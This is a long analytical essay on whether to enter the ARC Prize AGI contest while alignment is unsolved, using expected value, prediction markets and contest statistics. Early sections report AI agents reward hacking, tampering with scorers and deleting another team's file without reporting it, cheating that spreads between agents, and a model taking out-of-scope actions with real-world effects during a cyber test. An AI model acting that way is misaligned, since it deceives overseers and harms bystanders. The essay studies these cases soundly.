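# Whether to enter a public AI development contest while alignment is unsolved: a decision analysis

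## The contests, the unsolved problem and the basics of decision analysis

A public AI contest is an open competition, with published rules and prizes, to build the AI system that best does a set task. Researchers have used such contests for decades to compare methods, and most, such as a contest to sort bird photographs, raise no moral question. The organisers of a few want to bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn and do whatever a person can. Some of the people who build today's most capable systems have warned that AGI could bring about a catastrophe, meaning that advanced AI kills most people or permanently takes control from them. The warning stems from the unsolved technical problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems that are more capable than people reliably do what people intend. So a programmer who could enter one of these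 AGI contests has to ask whether she should.

The same question applies to anyone considering a job in the race, the rivalry between companies and between states to build the most advanced AI first. A contest is easier to think through because it has an organiser, rules and a closing date, all of which the race lacks.

### The ARC Prize 2026

The ARC Prize is a good example because its organisers are open about what they want. It grew out of a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test for general intelligence, which he defined as the ability to learn new skills efficiently on problems for which nobody has prepared the system. The contest has run every year since 2024. For 2026, the organisation behind it, also called ARC Prize, offered $2 million in three tracks: one for a harder second version of the puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), one for a new set of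 games (ARC-AGI-3) and one for papers. The contest opened on 25 March and closed to submissions on 2 November, except for papers, which were accepted until 8 November. The organisers announced the results on 4 December.

ARC Prize gives three goals: to get more researchers to try new ideas, to make progress towards AGI open source (code that anyone may read, use and change), and to "Accelerate the discovery of AGI". An entrant can hardly treat faster AGI as an unforeseen side effect when the organiser gives it as a reason for paying her. But the stated goal is no evidence for or against any one entrant actually speeding it up.

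The prize money shapes what entrants work on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which sets the terms for the puzzle track, divides $700,000 into $275,000 for the eight best scores, $275,000 for the best written-up solution and a $150,000 bonus for reaching 85% on a private set of puzzles. The games track offers $850,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* assigns $700,000 of that to the first eligible agent to score 100%, and the sum stays on offer the following year if no agent does. Outside these two tracks, roughly $450,000 is left for papers.

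All three tracks require entrants to release the code and methods they wrote, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them freely, before they receive their official scores on the private test. Anything they borrowed must also be open source. A prizewinner on the puzzle track who declines to publish is disqualified. An entrant can watch her score on a public leaderboard as she works, but she can't wait for the official result before deciding whether her method is too good to give away. Submissions run offline on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, so they can't use a commercial model over the internet.

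An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the "before" grid in each pair into the "after" grid. The solver then gets a new "before" and has two attempts to produce the matching "after", with every cell correct. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell takes one of ten values, and a puzzle typically has three example pairs (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). In an invented example, each "before" shows several scattered shapes, and each "after" shows only the shape with a hole in it, repainted to match a dot in the corner. Every puzzle follows its own rule, so nobody can prepare by memorising old ones. Solvers need only the sort of knowledge that children have by about the age of four, such as what counts as an object and how to count a few of them. Chollet and colleagues gave each puzzle to between two and ten members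 of the public, and at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set.

ARC-AGI-3 also removes the worked examples. In *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organiser, ARC Prize, describes hundreds of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colour codes and a set of legal moves. The player has to try moves to learn how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there, and the levels get harder. The score compares the number of moves a system needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game, so a system that completes a level by long trial and error still scores badly.

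ARC Prize says it tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Anyone worried about alignment has reason to look closely at goal-setting, because the designers are rewarding systems that choose their own goals.

### What it means that alignment is unsolved

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Capability is what the system can do, whatever its aims. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, may have the same capability but different aims. Calling alignment unsolved means that researchers know of no method they trust to align systems more capable than people. This can be true even though today's models mostly do what their users ask.

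Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train these systems. They set a task, check the result automatically and reinforce whatever behaviour passes the check. But the check only approximates what they want. A system meant to learn to write correct code can instead learn just to make the tests pass, and developers can't tell the difference from the score alone. Researchers call this reward hacking, or just cheating. People can catch it while they can still inspect the work, but they would need some other safeguard for work that no person can follow.

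The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have kept to. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

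This wide spread is partly good news. The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some developers have evidently learned to reduce cheating, and alignment has made some progress. However, this progress is on tasks that people know how to check. The counts may also be too low, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), relies on an AI monitor to flag cheating in agents' runs. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

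How often a model cheats also depends on its circumstances, so a single rate for a model is an average over the conditions somebody chose. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents with that experience cheated, compared with 32% of those without it.

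A model's actions in a test sometimes have consequences outside the test environment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AISI asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's general releases. The incident is better evidence of what the model does with few restrictions than of how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour.

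None of this settles how likely a catastrophe is. The most useful public exchange on that question in 2026 was between a developer, Anthropic, and an outside reviewer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument links several judgements of likelihood. For instance, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment runs through a model's behaviour and has escaped notice, and "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training it used produced such misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that models may be able to tell when they are being tested more often than the company believes. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than it looks.

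Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk about right, but for a different reason, mainly that the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

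For someone thinking about a contest, I would weigh that reason above any cheating rate.

If the risk is low because systems are still too weak to cause the worst harms, that protection weakens as they become more capable, and the contest rewards people for making them more capable.

### The parts of a decision analysis

A decision analysis sets out a choice under uncertainty so that somebody else can check it. For example, Maya has to catch a train, and she can get to the station by bus for $3 or by taxi for $20. If she misses the train, a new ticket costs $60.

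Her options are the bus and the taxi, and she will take exactly one. The uncertain state is what she can't choose and doesn't know, which here is whether she arrives in time. The probabilities are conditional on the option she takes. Suppose she has a 20% chance of missing the train if she takes the bus and a 5% chance if she takes the taxi. The values measure how good or bad she considers each outcome, and for now we can express them in dollars.

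The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In symbols, for an option a and states s:

EV(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

All of Maya's outcomes are costs, so she wants the smaller number.

| Option | Fare | Chance of missing the train | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | $3 | 20% | $3 + 0.20 × $60 = $15 |
| Taxi | $20 | 5% | $20 + 0.05 × $60 = $23 |

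The bus is better by $8. But if Maya is on her way to a job interview, missing the train could cost her far more than $60. Call the full cost of missing it L. The two options are equally good when 3 + 0.20L = 20 + 0.05L, which gives an L of about $113. This is the break-even, the value of an uncertain quantity at which two options are equally good. Maya can now decide without putting an exact price on the interview, because she should take the taxi if missing it would be worse than losing $113.

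The answer depends on the gap between the two probabilities, not on their level. If both journeys were 30 percentage points riskier, the bus would still be better by $8. So two people who disagree wildly about how dangerous AI is can agree about a contest if they agree on how much one person's entry changes the danger. That change is her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise.

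Conditional probabilities are easy to estimate from the wrong data. If Maya looked up how often taxi passengers miss their trains, she might find a high rate, because people who are already late tend to take taxis. She needs to know what would happen if she took one now. Likewise, the fact that AI advanced quickly in a year when thousands of people entered contests doesn't show how it would have advanced with one fewer entrant.

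Let B be the total benefit of entering, Δp the amount by which entering raises the probability of catastrophe, and L the loss if catastrophe occurs. Entering breaks even when B = Δp × L. Nearly all the difficulty in using this formula is in estimating Δp. For one person, Δp is presumably tiny but uncertain, while L is enormous, so their product could be almost any size. Δp could even be negative if her work did more for alignment than for capability.

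Some people will object to using expected value to decide whether to enter. They may believe that taking part in a dangerous project is wrong however little they contribute to it. The method can include a moderate version of this view by assigning a negative value to taking part, separate from its consequences. An absolute prohibition doesn't fit the method, and someone who accepts one doesn't need the calculation.

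### What a would-be entrant can choose

The 2026 contest is over, so anyone deciding now is deciding about the next one. The 2026 terms are the best guide to it, though some will change. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-2 format has ended now that four teams have passed the 85% mark, the $700,000 prize for the games is still unclaimed, and the organisers hope to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. A would-be entrant has five options.

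1. She can enter fully, which means building a system, submitting it and publishing it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, gives an idea of the labour. That entry started from an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and compressed it to fit the contest's limited hardware. Agents running on the model wrote and tested programs for the puzzles, and for the games kept files of confirmed and discarded rules. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, with no single one decisive. Whatever else she could have done with that much skilled time is part of the price.

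2. She can enter only the paper track. This takes less machinery and leaves her freer to choose what she works on. The awards are still for papers on how to do well at ARC-AGI, however, and the publication rule still applies. Nor is it a consolation prize: in 2025, as Chollet and colleagues record, the best paper won $50,000 and the best score $25,000.

3. She can wait a year and then decide. The unclaimed games prize may still be there, or someone may have won it. Waiting is worth something only if she might learn a fact in the meantime that would change her mind, so she should be able to name one.

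4. She can do alignment work instead, whether as a job, a research project or a few evenings a week. If it is the competing she enjoys, Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get AI models to break their safeguards. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. That is safety testing, which overlaps with alignment research without being the same thing.

5. She can stay out and spend the time on something unconnected with AI. This is the baseline against which to measure the other four.

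The options must be mutually exclusive for the arithmetic to work. Someone who would enter the contest and also spend her weekends on alignment should list that as a sixth option with its own probabilities, rather than combine the best features of two others. If she wouldn't actually do the alignment work in the fourth option after staying out of the contest, then entering wouldn't displace that work, and she should compare entering with whatever she would do instead.

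## One competitor's reasoning about the ARC Prize, step by step

Someone who wanted to enter the ARC Prize wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, to work out whether they should. They had already started building a solution when they asked whether taking part would benefit society. The paper award interested them most. Chollet and colleagues report that the organisers gave $75,000 to three papers in 2024.

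The competitor considered two methods. The first was to list the ways AI could turn out, give each a probability, estimate how each action would change those probabilities, and choose the action that most raises the chance of a good outcome. This is an expected-value calculation in which every outcome is worth either one or zero. The second was to get the probabilities from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The competitor got as far as listing the outcomes for the first method and ended without a plan for the second.

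### Six possible futures

The competitor's list of futures makes a small tree:

```
Pause, then "alignment between humans" ........ good
Pause or no pause
 ├─ Closed AI
 │   ├─ power becomes concentrated ............ bad
 │   └─ power stays spread out ................ good
 └─ Open AI
     ├─ AI is aligned ......................... good
     ├─ AI is not aligned ..................... bad
     └─ biological weapons .................... bad
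```

A pause means a limit on computing power and, if anyone can enforce it, on research into better algorithms. "Closed AI" is a future in which a small group owns systems much better than anything the public can run. "Open AI" (not the company) is a future in which public models that people run on their own machines come very close to the best. "Alignment between humans", as distinct from technical alignment, means that inequality has stopped growing and people can solve problems in which each person gains by doing something that harms everyone. The competitor would achieve this through a form of wealth insurance, decentralised government and strong decentralised surveillance.

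The tree's biological weapons branch covers only attacks that kill more than 25% of humanity, so an attack that killed 20% would not fit any branch. Two branches can also overlap, because somebody might use an early open model to make a weapon before a later model turned out to be aligned.

The competitor expected their entry to strengthen open AI and so spread power more evenly. They also expected it to bring AI sooner, so that fewer people would die waiting for its benefits, and thought a paper could publicise their ideas about alignment. But people can strip the safeguards from open models, which makes biological weapons more likely. The competitor found these considerations hard to weigh but leaned towards entering, and leaned further that way after some later thoughts.

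The decision tree has a branch for misalignment but doesn't list it among the downsides of entering. The competitor was very optimistic about inner alignment, which is whether a trained system adopts the goal its developers tried to give it. Readers couldn't check the ideas behind that optimism because they had not yet been published. Even if the ideas are good, the competitor could publish them without entering a contest, so only the extra readers the contest brings count as a benefit of entering.

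### Near-immortality and diminishing returns

The competitor thinks technology may let people live almost forever. Anything that happens in such a future would matter for much longer, so they decide to consider only futures in which people become nearly immortal.

Very long lives can dominate a calculation of expected lifespan. A 10% chance of living 10,000 years adds 1,000 years to the average, while a 90% chance of living to 80 adds only 72. But nobody becomes nearly immortal if advanced AI kills everyone, so considering only futures with near-immortality leaves out the worst catastrophes. The competitor instead needs the premise that losing a very long life is a very large loss. This premise makes a catastrophe worse, but it also makes each death during a delay worse. The competitor raises the second point as an objection to their own view, noting that about 1% of the population dies each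 year.

Their next premise is that getting AI right matters more than getting it quickly. The argument uses the knapsack problem, a standard computer science puzzle in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. In the competitor's version, the items are goals, each item's weight is the amount of AI that goal requires, and the weight limit is the amount of AI people have. They claim that the best achievable value grows logarithmically, meaning that each tenfold increase in AI adds the same amount of value.

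The argument supports diminishing returns. If every goal required one unit of AI, people would pursue the most valuable goal first, then the next, so no unit would add more value than the one before it. (This pattern can break for a while if goals require different amounts of AI. If one great goal requires ten units, the first nine achieve little and the tenth achieves a lot.) How quickly the returns diminish depends on how much each goal is worth. The table shows the total value for three invented sets of goals, where k is a goal's rank from best to worst.

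| Value of the k-th best goal | Total with 10 units | With 100 units | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1/√k | 5.0 | 18.6 | 61.8 |
| 1/2^(k−1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the first row grows logarithmically, gaining about 2.3 with each tenfold increase. In the second row, a tenfold increase more than triples the total. In the third, people achieve nearly everything worthwhile with the first few units. If the x-th unit adds v(x), the total grows like a logarithm only when v(x) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/x. The knapsack problem doesn't show that human goals follow this pattern.

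The competitor says returns diminish because people have a finite number of goals. That would put a ceiling on the total value, which a logarithm doesn't have. The difference affects how much a delay matters. Suppose the amount of AI doubles every ten years once it arrives. If value is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same amount, so a world that starts ten years late always stays one doubling behind. If value has a ceiling, the late world eventually catches up. The competitor's view that an early start hardly matters in the long run therefore fits a ceiling better than a logarithm.

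The competitor argues that speed matters little, but still counts faster AI as a reason to enter. Faster AI could be a small benefit, but it also leaves less time to get AI right, and the competitor omits that drawback from the final trade-off. They do suggest that speed might help with alignment, because an AI that arrives while there is less computing power is less likely to become too powerful to control.

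### Whether closed AI would be safer

The tree has no branch for closed AI that is misaligned, because the competitor reasoned that a few leading companies could coordinate and build precautions into their products. The competitor later edited the post to say they were no longer sure of this, but that their doubt did not change their conclusion.

The competitor was right to doubt that closed development would ensure safety. A company that keeps its model private can stop outsiders from removing the safeguards, but it still has to know how to align the model. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating, the best and worst of the 20 models were both closed. A few companies may also race one another instead of coordinating.

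The edit matters more than the competitor thought. Suppose entering shifts a small amount of probability, ε, from closed AI to open AI and does nothing else. In a closed future, let c be the chance that power becomes concentrated and m₁ the chance of misalignment. In an open future, let m₂ be the chance of misalignment and b the chance of biological weapons. If these outcomes are equally bad and don't overlap, entering changes the chance of a good outcome by

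ε × [(c + m₁) − (m₂ + b)]

As an illustration with invented numbers, let c = 30%, m₂ = 25% and b = 10%. In the original tree m₁ is zero, so the bracket is −5 percentage points and entering does harm. If closed AI is as likely to be misaligned as open AI, m₁ is also 25%, so the bracket is +20 points and entering helps. The two misalignment terms cancel, leaving the risk of concentrated power to be weighed against the risk of biological weapons, which is close to the trade-off the competitor ended with. The edit can therefore reverse the answer, though here it favours entering, as the competitor already did.

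However, the formula leaves out speed. If the entry also speeds up AI development, alignment researchers have less time, and misalignment may become more likely in both kinds of future. With ε at one in a million, the gain in the example is 0.2 in a million, and an equal rise in the overall chance of misalignment would cancel it. The competitor also assumes that publishing a method strengthens open AI relative to closed AI, but closed companies can read it too.

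The competitor also argues that spreading power would be better for animals. A single ruler might be a psychopath and give animals nothing, while a large group would probably include some people with empathy. Since resources have diminishing returns, a reliable moderate share is better for animals than a gamble between a large share and none. This argument works if people's attitudes to animals vary independently, but enlarging the group helps much less if most people are indifferent to animals.

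### Estimating deaths from biological weapons

To gauge the weapons risk, the competitor asked eight AI models roughly how many people they expected to die from biological weapons developed with AI. The competitor dropped the highest and lowest answers and averaged the other six. The average was small compared with the number of deaths in an ordinary year, and the competitor concluded that the other considerations mattered more.

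Suppose the eight answers were 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 80 million. Their average is about 10 million. Dropping the highest and lowest answers cuts the average to about 64,000, less than 1/150 of what it was.

With a rare disaster, the extreme estimate may come from the only model that included the disaster. This differs from judged sports, some of which drop extreme scores because they are probably mistakes or signs of bias. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people gives an expected 80 million deaths, even though a much smaller death toll is by far the most likely. The tree's weapons branch requires more than 2 billion deaths, so even a 0.1% chance of reaching it means at least 2 million expected deaths, about 30 times the trimmed average.

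The highest answer could still be nonsense, and one such answer can ruin an ordinary average. The competitor could have asked each model for its probabilities and death tolls separately, then checked the ones behind the highest answer. The eight answers are also weaker evidence than eight independent estimates, because developers train these models on much of the same text and the models are likely to share mistakes. The decision depends on how many more deaths to expect if the competitor enters, not on the total number of deaths.

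The competitor also argues that slowing AI would do little to prevent these deaths, because humanity's preparedness for biological weapons depends on lasting traits, such as how intelligent and considerate people are. A world that is unprepared at one time will therefore probably be unprepared later.

Even if this premise is true, delay can still help a lot. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the world is prepared by 2030 and a 55% chance that it is prepared by 2035, and that once prepared, it stays prepared. A world that is unprepared in 2030 then has a 75% chance of being unprepared in 2035 (45 divided by 60), as the competitor expects. But the extra five years cut the chance of being unprepared from 60% to 45%. One contest entry would shift the arrival of AI by much less than five years, so it would change that chance by far less.

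### Asking a prediction market

The competitor never gave any of the six paths a probability or estimated how far one entry would shift them. They need the probabilities to tell whether the bracket in the formula is positive or negative, and the size of the shift to tell whether the effect is large enough to justify months of work. They hoped a prediction market might supply the missing numbers, and wanted its traders to read their analysis before betting.

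Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 4 cents suggests the event has about a 4% chance. A conditional market refunds all bets unless some other event happens. The competitor could open two conditional markets on whether AI will go well, one if they enter and one if they stay out. Once they decided, traders in the market for the rejected option would get their money back. The gap between the two prices would look like the effect of entering.

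The economist Robin Hanson has promoted this idea since 1999, and calls it futarchy when a government uses it to make decisions. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that the prices are the wrong guide to a decision, just as figures on how often taxi passengers miss their trains would have been for Maya. The market gives P(A | B), the chance of A when B happens, but a decision requires P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen.

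The same thing could happen with a contest. Suppose the competitor will probably enter if their method works and probably stay out if it doesn't. If it works, other people have probably found something similar, and AGI is closer than anyone thought. Give this a 50% chance. AI then goes well with a probability of 60%, compared with 70% otherwise, whatever the competitor does. They enter 90% of the time if the method works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The fair prices are:

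- if they enter, 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 61 cents
- if they stay out, 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 70 = 69 cents

Entering appears to lower the chance of a good outcome by 8 percentage points, but it has no effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, makes the same point with an example where the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, but the conditional probabilities of an attack still differ between the candidates.

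In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes a second set of markets, in which people bet on what the first set's prices will be just before the decision. By then, most of the facts that affect both the decision and the outcome should be public. He tries this on an invented election that an oil strike might influence, where one party's policies really add 3 percentage points more to GDP than the other's. The ordinary conditional markets show a gap of about 1.4 points, and the second set shows the full 3. He acknowledges that the second set can still fail if people decide based on something traders don't know. The competitor's private knowledge of whether the method works would be an example.

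Dynomight argues that it wouldn't help for the competitor to promise to do whatever the prices favoured either, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When the market closes, the coin with the more expensive contract gets flipped, and holders of the other contract get a refund. On present knowledge, coin A is more likely to land heads. But if other traders might learn the truth about coin B before the close, its contract is safer to hold. If they learn that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund, while if they learn that it always lands heads, the buyer will collect $1.

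Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this as a real market. The site's newsletter, in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, reports that traders bid coin B up to about 90%. It treats the result as a warning about bad design and compares it to gerrymandering, which is a problem for republics but not a reason to give up on them. In a comment on Dynomight's post, So8res objected that the reasoning holds only for bids too small to put coin B in the lead, and that anyone who pushes it into first place has to believe it deserves to be there. Dynomight accepted a narrower version, that a trader who knows they are placing the last bid has a reason to be honest.

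In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in the coin markets are badly biased. He blames information that comes out after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside knowledge trade and clearly announcing when the decision will be made. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests rejecting about 5% of approved changes at random, to show what happens without them.

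Hanson's argument is stronger for a single entrant, because she can meet his conditions. If she is undecided, she can publish what she knows and promise to enter if a coin lands heads and stay out if it lands tails. The result of the toss doesn't depend on whether her method works or how close AGI is, so the two prices would differ only by the effect traders expect her entry to have.

But that difference would be far too small to see. If her entry changes the chance of a good outcome by one in a million, fair prices differ by a ten-thousandth of a cent. Traders also have little reason to get the prices right, because anyone who correctly bets on human extinction will never collect. Even a bet that can pay out may take too long. The Manifold newsletter describes a 50-cent contract that a trader believes is worth 80 cents and that has an even chance of being refunded. On average it returns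 65 cents. If it took twenty years to settle, the same 50 cents would have grown to about $1.10 in a savings account at 4%.

Few people trade on such questions anyway. *Mantic Monday* lists whether AI will be misaligned among the important questions that the large markets neglect, and reports that sports make up 81% of monthly volume at Kalshi, one of the two largest. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* asked a simple question about when AI would reach that score on Chollet's ARC puzzles, but only four people answered. Their median date was July 2026, and the question resolved to December 2024. Starting a serious market also costs money. Open Philanthropy (2014) records Hanson's guess that setting up markets on whether large companies should replace their chief executives would cost about $1 million, half of what the ARC Prize offered in 2026.

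Conditional markets are more useful for questions that people can settle soon. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes how the AI safety startup used them to choose three of nine proposed research projects. Traders bet on whether each project, if chosen, would produce a paper within nine months, whether a leading conference would accept it, and whether it would receive ten citations within a year. They also bet on how many upvotes a blog post about the work would get.

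Bailey noticed that Geodesic averaged the separate predictions even though some applied only if the project produced a paper. A project with an 80% chance of producing a paper, and then a 50% chance of passing each of the two later tests, would total 80 + 50 + 50 = 180. A project with a 20% chance of producing a paper that was then certain to pass both tests would total 20 + 100 + 100 = 220 and win. Geodesic confirmed this but thought such a case unlikely.

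A would-be entrant could open a market of this kind on whether another team will build on her published method within a year if she enters. The answer would help her estimate ε, though it wouldn't show whether AI will go well.

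## How much difference one more entrant makes

The competitor never estimated ε, the amount by which one entry shifts the future. A would-be entrant can estimate it by first working out how much lower the best score in the contest would be without her, and then how much a better score matters to the companies that build the most capable models. The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the evidence on the second is mixed.

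### The odds of raising the best score

Suppose a newcomer joins a contest that n teams have already entered, and each team's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 teams is then equally likely to come first, so the newcomer's chance of winning is 1/(n + 1).

If she comes second or lower, the best score is the same as it would have been without her. If she comes top, she raises it by her lead over the runner-up. So:

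expected gain = 1/(n + 1) × average lead of first over second

The average lead depends on how the scores are spread out.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the n + 1 scores cut that range into n + 2 gaps with the same average length. The average lead is therefore 1/(n + 2), and the expected gain is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). This matches the rise in the expected best score from n/(n + 1) to (n + 1)/(n + 2).

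If scores are exponential, most teams score low, and each equal step up in score eliminates the same fraction of the remaining teams. For example, half of the teams that reach 10 points might reach 20, and half of those might reach 30. The winner's average lead is therefore the same however good the runner-up is. This average is called the scale, and it equals the mean score. The expected gain from one more entrant is the scale divided by n + 1.

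In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few scores are far higher than the rest. One example is a Pareto distribution with a lowest score of 1, where the fraction of teams scoring above x is 1/x². In this case, the winner's average lead is half the winner's average score, so it keeps growing as more teams join. The expected gain from one more entrant is about 0.89/√n.

The table uses the number of teams in 2025 (1,455) and in 2026 (8,466).

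| | n = 1,455 | n = 8,466 | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of coming top | 0.069% | 0.012% | 5.8 |
| Gain, uniform scores from 0 to 1 | 0.00000047 | 0.000000014 | 34 |
| Gain, exponential (in units of the mean score) | 0.00069 | 0.00012 | 5.8 |
| Gain, Pareto (in units of the lowest score) | 0.023 | 0.0096 | 2.4 |

The rows use different units, so only the last column can be compared across them. When the field grew nearly sixfold, a newcomer's expected gain would have fallen by a factor of 34 with uniform scores but only 2.4 with heavy tails. Uniform scores are a fair model of a contest in which many teams score near the maximum. A new and very hard test, on which most teams score close to zero, looks more like one of the other two distributions.

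### Three years of results

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a long period of slow progress before the first contest under that name. The best score on the original puzzles rose from 20% in 2020 to only 33% by early 2024, then reached 55.5% within five months. The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so its lower score doesn't mean performance fell. The 2026 figures come from Faisal's report of the ARC Prize results, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score for the puzzles.

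| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | 17,789 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Best private score | 55.5% (ARC-AGI-1) | 24.03% (ARC-AGI-2) | 91.25% (ARC-AGI-2), 72.56% (ARC-AGI-3) |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |

The 2026 team count covers both the puzzle and games tracks, so each track had a smaller field than 8,466.

In these results, the gap between the top two teams shows how much the best team mattered each year. In 2024 the team MindsAI scored 55.5% and the ARChitects 53.5%, so without MindsAI the best score would have been 2 points lower. In 2025 the winners, NVARC, led the ARChitects by 7.5 points. In 2026 four teams scored above 85% on the puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, led by less than 6.25 points.

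A team's effect can be larger than its lead, though. MindsAI couldn't win a prize in 2024 because it kept its code private, but it had pioneered the method that the ARChitects and several others then worked out for themselves. Without MindsAI, the ARChitects might not have reached 53.5%. NVARC in turn built on the ARChitects' published 2024 system.

The teams are also far from interchangeable. MindsAI, the ARChitects and Guillermo Barbadillo were among the four highest scorers in 2024, and all three finished in the top five in 2025. If all 1,455 teams had been equally likely to do well, the chance of at least three of the 2024 top four finishing in the top five would have been less than one in ten million. Many entries are variations on one another. In the summer of 2026, ARC Prize told newcomers that the fastest way to start was to copy a template or an existing submission. That June, two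 of the three teams that won interim prizes for the games had built on the same official template and ran the same Google model.

The 2025 scores allow a rough guess at how many teams were really competing. With exponential scores, the winner's average lead over second place is the scale, second place leads third by half the scale, third leads fourth by a third of it, and so on. The gaps between the five best scores imply a scale of about 8.4 points. At that scale, 1,455 independent teams would produce a best score of about 66%, far above the actual 24%. Ten teams would come much closer:

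| Place | Team | Actual score | Expected with ten independent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.0% | 24.6% |
| 2 | The ARChitects | 16.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | MindsAI | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.5% | 7.1% |

Five scores are too few to establish a distribution, and one with a heavier tail could fit them about as well, so I wouldn't put much weight on the estimate of ten serious contenders. But a newcomer's effect depends heavily on whether she is one more draw among 1,455 or an eleventh serious contender. As one more draw, she adds an expected 0.006 points to the best score. As an eleventh serious contender, she has a 9% chance of winning and adds about 0.8 points.

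### Someone with an unusual idea

The formula 1/(n + 1) also doesn't hold for an entrant whose idea is unlike everyone else's. Suppose the other 1,455 scores are exponential with a mean of 1. Her idea has a 50% chance of failing completely and scoring 0. If it works, her score is exponential with a mean of 2. Her average score is 1, the same as anyone else's, but her chance of coming top is 1.2%, about 17 times the ordinary chance. Her expected gain is 34 times the ordinary one because she also tends to win by more when she wins.

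A contest that counts only the best score rewards this kind of gamble. In the same example, an idea that fails 98.5% of the time adds as much to the expected best score as an ordinary entry does. With 8,466 teams, an idea can fail 99.4% of the time and still add as much as an ordinary entry.

An unusual idea can also matter without winning, because other teams can combine it with their own methods. Case and Danger, for example, paired a program-searching system with the 2025 winner and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It is also less likely that somebody else would have submitted the same idea a month later.

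The stronger an entrant's reason to enter, the less she can assume that her entry makes no difference. If she thinks her method is good enough to win, she should use the same estimate when she asks whether it could speed up AI. For example, if she gives herself a one-in-ten chance of the prize, she can't also assume that her chance of having any effect is only one in 8,467.

### Whether contest methods reach the frontier

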